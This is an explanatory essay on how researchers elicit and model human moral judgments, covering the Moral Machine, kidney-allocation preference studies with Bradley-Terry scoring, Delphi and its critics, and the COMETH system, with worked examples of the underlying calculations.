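Much of the evidence about how people make moral judgments comes from elicitation, in which a researcher describes cases and asks people what is right. The researcher's choice of wording, allowed answers and cases can each change the result. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* that the wording and order of dilemmas can shift people's answers in a consistent direction. They add that a program built to predict human judgments would have to reproduce these shifts, while one meant to judge coherently might need to avoid them.

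### Wording the question and the answer

"What would you do?" asks people to predict their own behaviour, while "What should be done?" asks for a moral judgment. A father might say he would save his own daughter before two strangers and still think he ought to save the strangers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked which of two patients *should* get a kidney, not which one the participant would give it to. But in their second study, a window then asked participants to confirm that they were about to give the kidney to the patient they had chosen, which framed the choice as their own action.

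Researchers also choose between ratings and forced choices. A rating can show whether an act seems slightly wrong or terrible, but one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. A forced choice avoids that problem but shows only which option a person ranks higher, and both may seem wrong to them. People who are indifferent must still pick an option, so their answers look like preferences. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) shows a prototype of a kidney survey with a "Flip a coin" button, which the researchers did not use in the survey itself. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models can be just as sensitive to wording and response format as people.

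If everyone sees the same fixed cases, researchers can compare people, countries or dates directly, but the result may depend on some detail of the story. A program can instead generate cases by combining features at random. This makes it easier to estimate how much each feature matters on its own, although some combinations are odd and many are too easy to reveal much. Hard cases are also difficult to write by hand. For their first study, Boerstler and colleagues wrote three pairs of patients that they expected to divide opinion, but only one pair met their standard of less than 75% agreement.

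### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of generated cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues launched in June 2016. It shows a self-driving car with failed brakes that can stay on course or swerve, and someone dies either way. Visitors choose what the car should do in 13 dilemmas. The program draws the possible victims from 20 characters, who differ in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. Each of these differences is the subject of two dilemmas, as is the number of lives at stake, and the last dilemma mixes characters freely. The program also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether saving them requires the car to swerve.

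By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people, and the total later reached about 40 million from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Most countries agreed on the direction of these preferences but differed in their strength. For example, the preference for sparing pedestrians who obeyed the law was stronger in countries with a stronger rule of law.

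Critics object that real crashes rarely offer exactly two options, each with a certain outcome. The scenario also requires several unlikely events, with a car speeding near a crossing, brakes that fail and pedestrians who stand still. The designers reply that simple cases isolate the effect of one feature, such as age. They add that ordinary driving involves similar trade-offs on a smaller scale. A car that gives a lorry more room moves closer to the cyclist on its other side, and over millions of miles such choices affect who dies. In their example, one driving program kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. The designers accept that answers about a single crash do not settle which program is better.

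Another objection is that people choose differently at a computer than they do when driving. This matters less, because the site's questions are about what a car should do, and few people would want a car to react like a frightened driver.

The forced choice is a more serious problem. People who think a car should ignore age have no way to say so. If they pick at random, their answers will roughly cancel out, and the total will reflect only the people who do care about age. The preference for sparing the young therefore does not show that most people want cars to take age into account. A German expert commission ruled out any discrimination by age in its guidelines for automated vehicles, and some of the site's visitors may have agreed. Visitors also chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries.

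### Inferring one person's values from a few answers

Thirteen answers say little about how much one person cares about each of the features that the site varies. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, make up for this by using what other people answered. Their model first translates the characters and their circumstances into 18 abstract features, such as "young", "old", "female" and "doctor". Each person has a weight for each feature, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone the car saves. If *U* is the utility of swerving minus the utility of staying on course, then

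*P*(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

The model also assumes that people's weights vary around the average for their group, such as a country. It estimates the group and individual weights together by hierarchical Bayesian inference, the method that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues attribute to children.

A simplified example shows how the group's answers affect the estimate for one person. Suppose the average weight on saving a child is 1 in some group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One woman's answers alone suggest a weight of 3, with a standard error of 1. The estimate averages the two figures, counting each in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty, which is 4 for the group and 1 for her answers. The result is (4 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 1.4, much closer to the group's average than to her own figure. If she answered enough questions to cut the standard error to 0.25, the estimate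 would rise to (4 × 1 + 16 × 3) / 20 = 2.6.

The model also learns which weights are correlated across people. If people who put a high weight on infants also tend to put a high weight on pregnant women, a person's answer about an infant helps predict their answer about a pregnant woman.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The predictions kept improving as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. A version that treated each respondent separately did not improve, because it could not use anyone else's answers. Versions with a single set of weights for everybody also did worse than the full model. The test treated all the respondents as one group, so it does not show that knowing someone's country helps. The predicted answers also came from the same sitting as the first eight, and people might answer differently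 a week later.

Response times offer some further support for the model. Among 1,727 Americans, respondents took longer over dilemmas for which the model predicted a near-50% chance of swerving, as expected if it correctly identifies which dilemmas are hard to decide.

### Scoring two kidney patients

Most research on whether people would answer differently a week later concerns kidney transplants. There are too few kidneys for the patients who need them, and people disagree about whether a patient's children, drinking or criminal record should count. Researchers usually describe two patients and ask who should get the only available kidney. They often analyse the answers with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

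In the Bradley-Terry model, each patient has a priority score, and the difference between the two scores determines the probability of each choice. If *β*(*f*) is the weight a participant puts on feature *f*, then

ln(*P*(choose A) / *P*(choose B)) = sum of *β*(*f*) × (A's value of *f* − B's value of *f*) over all features.

The two patients below come from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), but the feature weights are invented. Both patients would gain 10 years of life, have waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week after the transplant and have a 5% chance of rejecting the kidney, so those features cancel out. Obesity is scored from 0 (underweight) to 4 (morbidly obese).

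| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | A − B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent children | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 | −2 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Obesity level | 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | | −0.6 |

The probability of choosing Patient A is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%, so the model gives Patient B about a 65% chance of being chosen. B's three children slightly outweigh the drinking and the crimes.

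Researchers fit the weights by finding the values that make the participant's answers most probable. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends partly on how consistent the answers are. Doubling every weight in the table would leave B ahead but raise the chance of choosing B to 77%. Someone who cares deeply about children but answers erratically will get small weights, much like someone who cares only a little.

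The model also determines how comparisons combine. If a participant has a 73% chance of choosing A over B and a 73% chance of choosing B over C, the scores in each pair differ by 1. The scores of A and C must then differ by 2, which gives an 88% chance of choosing A over C, though real people may not follow this pattern.

### Choosing the next question

A fitted model can help a researcher choose the next question. Suppose the researcher wants to know how many extra years of life would outweigh having one dependent child. A participant chooses the parent when the childless patient would gain 2 more years than the parent, but chooses the childless patient when the difference is 18 years. A question about 10 years would be more informative than one about 1 year or 30. Computer scientists call this approach active learning. One version picks the pair of patients closest to the point where the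 fitted model switches from one choice to the other. A Bayesian version considers many plausible sets of weights and picks a pair for which they predict different choices.

A misleading early answer can affect every later question. If a distracted participant gives the wrong answer about 10 years, the search continues on the wrong side. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, using simulated participants whose weights they knew. They asked each participant up to 50 questions, chosen adaptively or at random, and tested the fitted model on 1,000 new pairs.

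Adaptive questions worked better than random ones as long as the simulated participants kept the same weights and answered consistently. When participants changed their weights partway through, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions if there were five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They also lost most of their advantage when participants followed if-then rules that a weighted sum could not represent.

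The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method still beat random questions if participants had fixed weights and wavered only when two patients scored about the same. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, the method beat random questions only when the variation was small. Before using adaptive questions, a researcher would want to know how steady people's answers are and whether weights describe them well.

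### Asking the same question again

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients and features in a different order so that participants would be less likely to notice. For each repeated pair, response stability is

(number of times the participant gave their more common answer) / (number of times the pair appeared).

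Someone who chose Patient A seven times out of ten would score 70%. The score cannot fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin at each of ten presentations would average about 62%, so a stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds.

Among the 52 people analysed in the second study, stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three that divided opinion. Only five participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair. Haste does not seem to explain the changes, since on one pair participants took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Their answers were also less stable when the two patients scored similarly under their fitted weights, as expected if they found those cases hard.

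People change their answers to other moral questions at similar rates. Boerstler and colleagues cite research on trolley-like dilemmas in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their judgment about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues ran a larger version with eight features and up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly divided. They were also less stable among people whose answers depended on many features than among people who used only a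 few.

### A change of mind or noise?

A single switch from Patient B to Patient A does not show that a participant's values have changed, because her answers also vary by chance. With the invented weights above, she would choose A 35% of the time even if her values stayed the same. If she came to care twice as much about crime, its weight would go from −0.4 to −0.8, the total would become +0.2, and she would choose A 55% of the time.

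To look for changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Their measure, model stability, corrects for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Stability tended to be lower for sessions further apart, but the correlation with time was weak (−0.12).

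Sixty answers do not determine eight weights exactly, so two models of the same participant may differ even if the participant has not changed. Boerstler and colleagues had measured this problem in their earlier data by simulating participants who always followed the same ranked rules. Models fitted to different sessions of a simulated participant agreed on about 88% of pairs. Those fitted to different sessions of a real participant agreed on about 80%, so imperfect fitting does not explain all the disagreement. Models of two different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person.

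Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the simulated participants never wavered, since a real participant with constant weights who sometimes hesitated between similar patients would also produce models that agreed less often. A better comparison would simulate people with fixed weights who are as inconsistent as real participants were on the repeated pairs.

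Keswani and colleagues instead combine the two measures. They divided participants at the median of each, which gives four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a wider range of features |
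| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

The entropy of the features' importance in the fitted model measured how many features a person used. It is 0 if only one feature matters and about 2.08 if all eight matter equally. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with more stable answers.

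The people in the third row are the most likely to have answered noisily, since their answers varied while their models stayed much the same. Those in the second row are the most likely to have gradually changed their approach. The largest group is harder to interpret. Inconsistent answers make fitted models less reliable, so people with unstable answers tend to have unstable models whether or not their values change. The two measures were strongly correlated (0.65). Dividing at the median also means that about half the participants count as unstable, however steady people are in general.

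Even a clear trend has more than one explanation. A participant who uses fewer features by the fifth session may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of reading scenarios about kidney patients. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. When the researchers trained it on a single session, its errors for the least stable group generally increased with the number of questions each person had answered since that session.

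### What fitted weights miss

Some errors come from the form of the model and would remain even if people never changed their answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to choose between the patients in each of three pairs and explain their choices. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers they saw. Several cared whether a patient had any children but not how many. Some counted waiting time only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

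A single weight per child cannot represent a participant who cares whether a patient has children but not how many. Suppose that having any children adds 1.5 to a patient's score. A weight of 0.5 per child gives the right difference between a patient with three children and a patient with none. But it also predicts a 73% chance that the participant will choose a patient with three children over an otherwise identical patient with one, although the participant would not care which of them got the kidney.

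Other interviewees weighed a feature differently depending on the rest of the case. For two of them, having children mattered only if the children or the patient were young. Another first compared the years of life each patient would gain and considered children only if those figures were close. One interviewee, P18, ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was small and decided by years of life instead.

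That last habit can produce choices that no scoring system can represent. For example, someone might decide by waiting time if the waits differ by more than two years, and otherwise by years of life gained.

| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 20 |
| C | 7 | 15 |

This person would choose A over B and B over C, because the waiting times are close and the first patient in each pair would gain more years. But they would choose C over A, because C has waited four years longer. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

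The fitted model also leaves out indecision. Six interviewees lacked confidence in their judgments or wanted more information, and four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work should not count, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Another chose a patient and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," though a survey would record that answer the same way as a confident one.

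If Haidt is right that people often find reasons after reaching a verdict, the rules interviewees describe may not be the ones that produced their choices. Interviewees also tended to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital, perhaps partly because the researchers had asked them to imagine serving on a hospital committee.

### What researchers have tried

One remedy is a more flexible model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace the fixed weight on each feature with a curve that the program learns from the participant's choices. The curve can have a threshold, and its shape can depend on another feature. The program adds up the curves' values for each patient and compares the two totals, much as the Bradley-Terry model does.

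For one participant in the kidney data of Boerstler and colleagues, the program found that the step from no children to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and that years of life gained mattered only for patients without children. An ordinary model with fixed weights missed both patterns but still predicted 76% of this person's choices, compared with 78% for the new model. Averaged over all participants, the two models tied at 90% in one study and scored 89% and 90% in the other. The new model describes the choices in terms closer to those people use in interviews, but such small differences in accuracy are little evidence that it captures how they actually decide. It still gives each patient a score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle like the one above.

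Sheraz and colleagues trained models on all participants' choices together and added a measure of how consistently each participant had answered repeated pairs. Across three kinds of model and two datasets, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 0.7. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a person's consistency does not reveal which patient they prefer.

Other methods give more weight to recent answers or allow for random errors. Keswani and colleagues discuss both in *Moral Change or Noise?* but do not test them on their data. Favouring recent answers makes sense if the person has thought the matter through, but not if they have stopped paying attention. A method that allows for random errors could mistake a real change of mind for an error.

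Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. Repeating them shows which answers are unstable but not why, so the interview study suggests adding short discussions to surveys. It also suggests asking participants to fill in a missing number that would make two patients equally deserving, such as how many years of life would make up for having no children. This would locate the balance point directly and avoid a forced choice, although earlier research found that people's answers to such questions can conflict with their choices between complete profiles.

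Asking people what influenced them is less reliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants who finished all five sessions rated the importance of each feature. The people with the most stable answers gave ratings that differed most from the fitted models, probably because they said several features mattered while their choices depended on only a few.

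## What does a model trained on everyday moral judgments learn?

Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, takes a short description of almost any everyday act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude", whereas a model with eight weights can only choose between kidney patients. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, and the public sent its online demo more than four million queries.

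### The Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, lists four sources for the collection. Most of the judgments came from educated, white Americans who did small paid tasks online.

| Source | Items | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday acts, with rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
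| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories in which someone acts morally or immorally |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, with labels for offensive content |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, clear-cut situations |

The researchers made the 1.7 million items from a smaller number of opinions. For example, they turned the rule about protecting feelings into one statement for Delphi to accept and an opposite one, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", for it to reject. They also turned acts into questions, added context from the original stories, and varied the punctuation and capitals.

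Delphi has two main modes. In yes/no mode, it takes a claim, such as "we should not pay women and men equally", and returns "no, we should". In free-form mode, it takes an act, labels it good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it is irresponsible". An early version could also compare two acts.

Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that a team including three of them had earlier trained further on common-sense questions. They chose it because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging that a child shouldn't touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. Training on the Norm Bank then raised the probability the model assigned to the annotators' answers. The loss for each item is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the annotator's answer,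 so raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.11.

### How well Delphi matches its annotators

In the main test, three crowdworkers checked each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 items it had not seen in training. A majority of the three accepted the answer for 92.8% of the items. The workers judged whether each answer was plausible, which is an easier standard than matching what they would have said themselves, since "it's rude" and "it's inconsiderate" may both be plausible answers to the same item.

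Delphi came close to its best performance with few training examples. Trained on 0.1% of the data, or roughly 1,700 items, it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% on the same measure when trained on the full set. This suggests that Delphi had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text, and that the Norm Bank mostly taught it which answers to give and improved its judgments in harder cases.

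The researchers also wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Whenever added context made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. When the size of the change also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. Averaging scores for individual words could not produce these results, because "save" and "please" are both pleasant words.

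A good model should also ignore context that doesn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested this by adding irrelevant text, or distractors, to Norm Bank scenarios. Negative distractors raised the average probability that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave to "it's wrong" from 33% to 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, negative distractors raised it from 29% to 33%, and neutral ones raised it to 35%. The study did not include Delphi, so we don't know how well Delphi resists distraction.

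### Later models on similar tests

GPT-3 answered 60.2% of Norm Bank items correctly, and GPT-4 answered 79.5% correctly without being given examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to teach language models morality explicitly. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later work suggests that explicit teaching is unnecessary.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) elicited moral judgments without human labels. It gave four open models 2,024 yes/no claims from the Norm Bank, such as "it's polite to quit a job with no notice". An algorithm then searched for a set of true and false labels that didn't contradict each other, each of which the model could predict from the others. These labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model. Training the models on their own labels worked about as well as training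 them on human labels, and slightly better for three of the four. The 81% is not directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8%, because the items and scoring differ, but it supports the idea that pretraining supplies much of the moral knowledge.

Larger models do very well on the related task of predicting how appropriate people find everyday behaviour. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of some combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any participant, and GPT-5 was more accurate than 97.8% of participants.

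The comparison favoured the models because they were asked to estimate the average rating, while people gave their own. A woman who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate, even if she knows exactly how others would rate it. The models also shared some errors. For example, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, whereas people gave it 6.4.

### Where Delphi goes wrong

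Some of Delphi's worst errors concerned serious crimes with an apparently good purpose. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that can lead Delphi to make mistakes people rarely make. A 2021 TechRadar headline reported that Delphi had justified sacrificing colonists to make a biological weapon, again if it created jobs. The Norm Bank contains few trade-offs of this kind. In most everyday examples, a good purpose improves an act, and Delphi may have extended that pattern to crimes that a good purpose cannot excuse.

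Delphi's judgments about other cultures are only sometimes accurate. It correctly classed greeting people with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it unclean and offensive.

To measure Delphi's social bias, the researchers combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, making 8,094 claims such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the claims. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the claims said that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

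The effect of "should" suggests that some of the failures were not prejudice. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a moral claim or a description of how the world treats them. The ambiguity is worse for the reversed items, which describe abuses and are scored as correct only if the model disagrees. If a model agrees that refugees are arbitrarily detained, the test counts this as bias, although in many places they are. The same ambiguity affects the results of Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that chat versions of their four models failed on 9.85% of the claims on average.

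### Adding constraints from above

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the crowd's errors, following John Rawls's view that moral principles and judgments about cases should correct each other. In the first, they paid annotators to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender and other identities. Training on the corrections produced Delphi+, which failed on 0.7% of the human-rights claims, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. The corrections still came from a crowd, so the researchers' only top-down influence was their choice of topics.

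The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, uses explicit rules. Given an act, it works as follows:

1. It rewords the act in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on each version and each part.
3. A second program infers likely causes and effects, such as someone's death, and the system checks these against ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill" and "do not deceive".
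4. It marks verdicts that conflict, discards some of them to reduce the conflicts, and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The fourth step scores each possible set of verdicts. Each verdict the system keeps adds 3 points if it is about the whole act or a rewording of it, and 1 point if it is about a part of the act or comes from a rule. Each conflict the system avoids adds 1 point. Suppose Delphi labels "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral but labels two rewordings as bad, and three rules also give "bad". The neutral verdict conflicts with the other five. Keeping all six verdicts gives a score of 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 12. Dropping the neutral verdict loses 3 points but avoids five conflicts, for a score of 14, so the system drops it and outputs "bad".

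Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demo but 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Its main advantage is that a user can see which verdicts and rules led to an answer and change a rule they disagree with. Someone still has to choose the rules, and Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's rules to show that the method works and do not endorse his theory.

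### Is predicting a crowd's verdict ethics?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a program like Delphi would be unsafe however accurate it became. They compare it to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close, as anyone could confirm by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such check, so an average of moral judgments shows only what most people currently think. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a program trained on their judgments could reproduce those views. Past majorities accepted slavery, and opinion changed because people argued against them.

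Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi passes judgment when it outputs "it's wrong", even if its designers intended it only to describe opinion. They note that the designers called the Norm Bank a "moral textbook" and praised the diversity of its judgments. Conflicting answers are useful in a survey because they show that people disagree, but they make a guide to conduct inconsistent.

They also object that nobody is accountable for the verdicts. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments, but they have no control over the new ones Delphi derives from those judgments. The developers can present Delphi's verdicts as the voice of the people. If a company built such verdicts into an automated system, a customer who lost out would struggle to find anyone to argue with.

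Other objections concern the data. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is more health advice than a moral judgment. It answers "you shouldn't" to both drinking coffee while pregnant and drinking coffee as a Mormon, although the first is a medical matter and the second a religious one. Short descriptions also leave out context that may change a verdict. In one experiment that Talat and colleagues cite, people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

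In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of American participants, which they don't necessarily endorse. They say Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to daily life. They argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for researchers' own values than writing rules would, though they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. They cite Talat and colleagues for the view that moral disagreement makes the project hopeless, and reply that research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy has found important similarities between people's moral systems.

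The first part of this reply would be stronger if Delphi's answers reflected it. "It's wrong" sounds like a verdict, and many of the demo's users probably took it as one, rather than as a forecast that most of the Americans asked would call the act wrong. Talat and colleagues' objection therefore fits the program that the public used, though it goes too far if they mean that any program that predicts moral judgments must also endorse them, since an opinion poll does not endorse its results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also attributes part of the criticism to the presentation of Delphi as a future source of moral judgment.

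The appeal to shared morality is less convincing. A widely shared moral view can be wrong, as the acceptance of slavery was, and judgments collected mostly from one country can't show which views are universal.

Talat and colleagues would prefer AI developers to build in safeguards that, like seat belts, protect people without any understanding of ethics. This works when everyone agrees on what counts as harm. But a filter for abusive messages has to separate abuse from rough humour, and whoever labels the examples will be making moral judgments. Developers still have to decide whose judgments to use and who is responsible for the result.

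### Learning contexts instead of single verdicts

Delphi returns one answer per situation and doesn't show how many people would reject it. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system that starts from the full distribution of people's answers. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for one's own benefit. Each of 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support".

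In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The reported proportions correspond to 17 people, of whom 10 supported the farmer, 4 were neutral and 3 blamed him. COMETH processes the case in three stages.

A language model first reduces the story to its central act, "shoots a stranger", and the system then groups the story with others about killing to protect.

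Second, COMETH compares the farmer's spread of answers with the average spread in each existing cluster of stories about that act. Morlat and colleagues call these clusters moral contexts. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D* = sum of *p*(*r*) × ln(*p*(*r*) / *q*(*r*)) over the three answers *r*,

where *p* is the scenario's share of each answer and *q* is the cluster's. It is 0 when the two spreads are identical.

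| | Blame | Neutral | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer (*p*) | 0.176 | 0.235 | 0.588 |
| Cluster 1 (*q*) | 0.081 | 0.332 | 0.587 |
| *p* × ln(*p* / *q*) | 0.137 | −0.081 | 0.001 |

The total is about 0.06, below the threshold of 0.12, so the story can join cluster 1. If no cluster had been close enough, COMETH would have started a new one. It also merges clusters that become very similar, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

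The third stage lets the system predict people's answers to a story without surveying them. A language model lists features that the stories in each cluster share, and COMETH learns how much weight to give each feature. The farmer's story gets a 1 for "rural barn", "late at night" and "armed attacker". Its scores for the five clusters are 1.02, 0.44, −0.27, 0.74 and −1.69, which convert to probabilities of about 38%, 21%, 10%, 28% and 3%. COMETH picks cluster 1, where the most common answer is "support", which matches the answer most participants gave.

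The trace also shows a weakness. As worded, the story does not say that the stranger was armed or attacked anyone. The only person with a weapon is the farmer, so the language model may have confused the two. An explicit list of features at least lets someone notice the mistake.

### Does COMETH beat a prompted model?

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matched the majority answer in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for language models that were only given the story and asked for a verdict. They used three open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B. None was among the strongest available, and the first two are small.

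The 30% average seems to count unusable replies as errors. Llama gave none of the three permitted answers 20% to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. Qwen always gave a permitted answer and matched the majority in 44% to 46% of scenarios. With Qwen as its language model, COMETH matched it in 57% to 63%, which is better but less than double. The results also differ greatly between acts. The ranges below cover the different prompts.

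| Act | Qwen alone | COMETH with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying for one's own benefit | 42–46% | 26–36% |

COMETH was much better on three of the acts and worse on the other three. It had an advantage because it learned from the same participants' answers to other scenarios, while the prompted models received none. A fairer comparison would give a strong model some of those answers first. It would also include a program that always gives the most common answer for each kind of act, which might do well on killing to protect without using any context.

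Agreement depends heavily on the quality of the features. When Morlat and colleagues used features they chose by hand while writing the stories, agreement reached 90% for euthanasia and 94% for illegal protest, but only 20% for lying for one's own benefit. Perhaps what people care about in a selfish lie is harder to express as facts that are either present or absent.

### What one accuracy figure hides

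Neither Delphi's 92.8% nor COMETH's 60% reflects how much people disagreed. In the farmer's case, 7 of the 17 participants did not give the majority answer, yet a program that outputs "support" gets full marks and one that outputs either "neutral" or "blame" gets zero. With only 17 participants, the margin of error on the 59% who supported the farmer is more than 20 percentage points either way, so another 17 people might well have given a different majority answer.

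Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a well-judged forecast from an overconfident one. Suppose 55% of people think it is wrong to read a partner's messages. If one program predicts 55% and another predicts 95%, both count as correct because both identify the majority view. The loss used in training does differ: averaged over everyone's answers, it is about 0.69 for the first program and 1.38 for the second. A model like Delphi could therefore learn something about how divided people are if its training data include several people's answers to the same question, but reporting only its most probable answer discards that information.

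The choice of test items can hide disagreement too. ETHICS, one of the Norm Bank's sources, excludes scenarios on which annotators did not largely agree. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases in which a model would most need to represent more than one view. Jiang and colleagues handled this better when they tested Delphi-Hybrid. They collected five judgments on each difficult query and reported results separately for queries with and without unanimous agreement.

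*Who Gets the Kidney?* recommends checking whether a model reproduces the range of people's answers as well as the majority choice, since the language models it tested tended to give a single recommendation even where people were divided. COMETH's clusters preserve some of this range, because they can separate a story that 40% of people condemn from one that 80% condemn. A standard clustering method often put such stories together. But COMETH still predicts a single answer for each story, and Morlat and colleagues suggest that it should sometimes express uncertainty or abstain.

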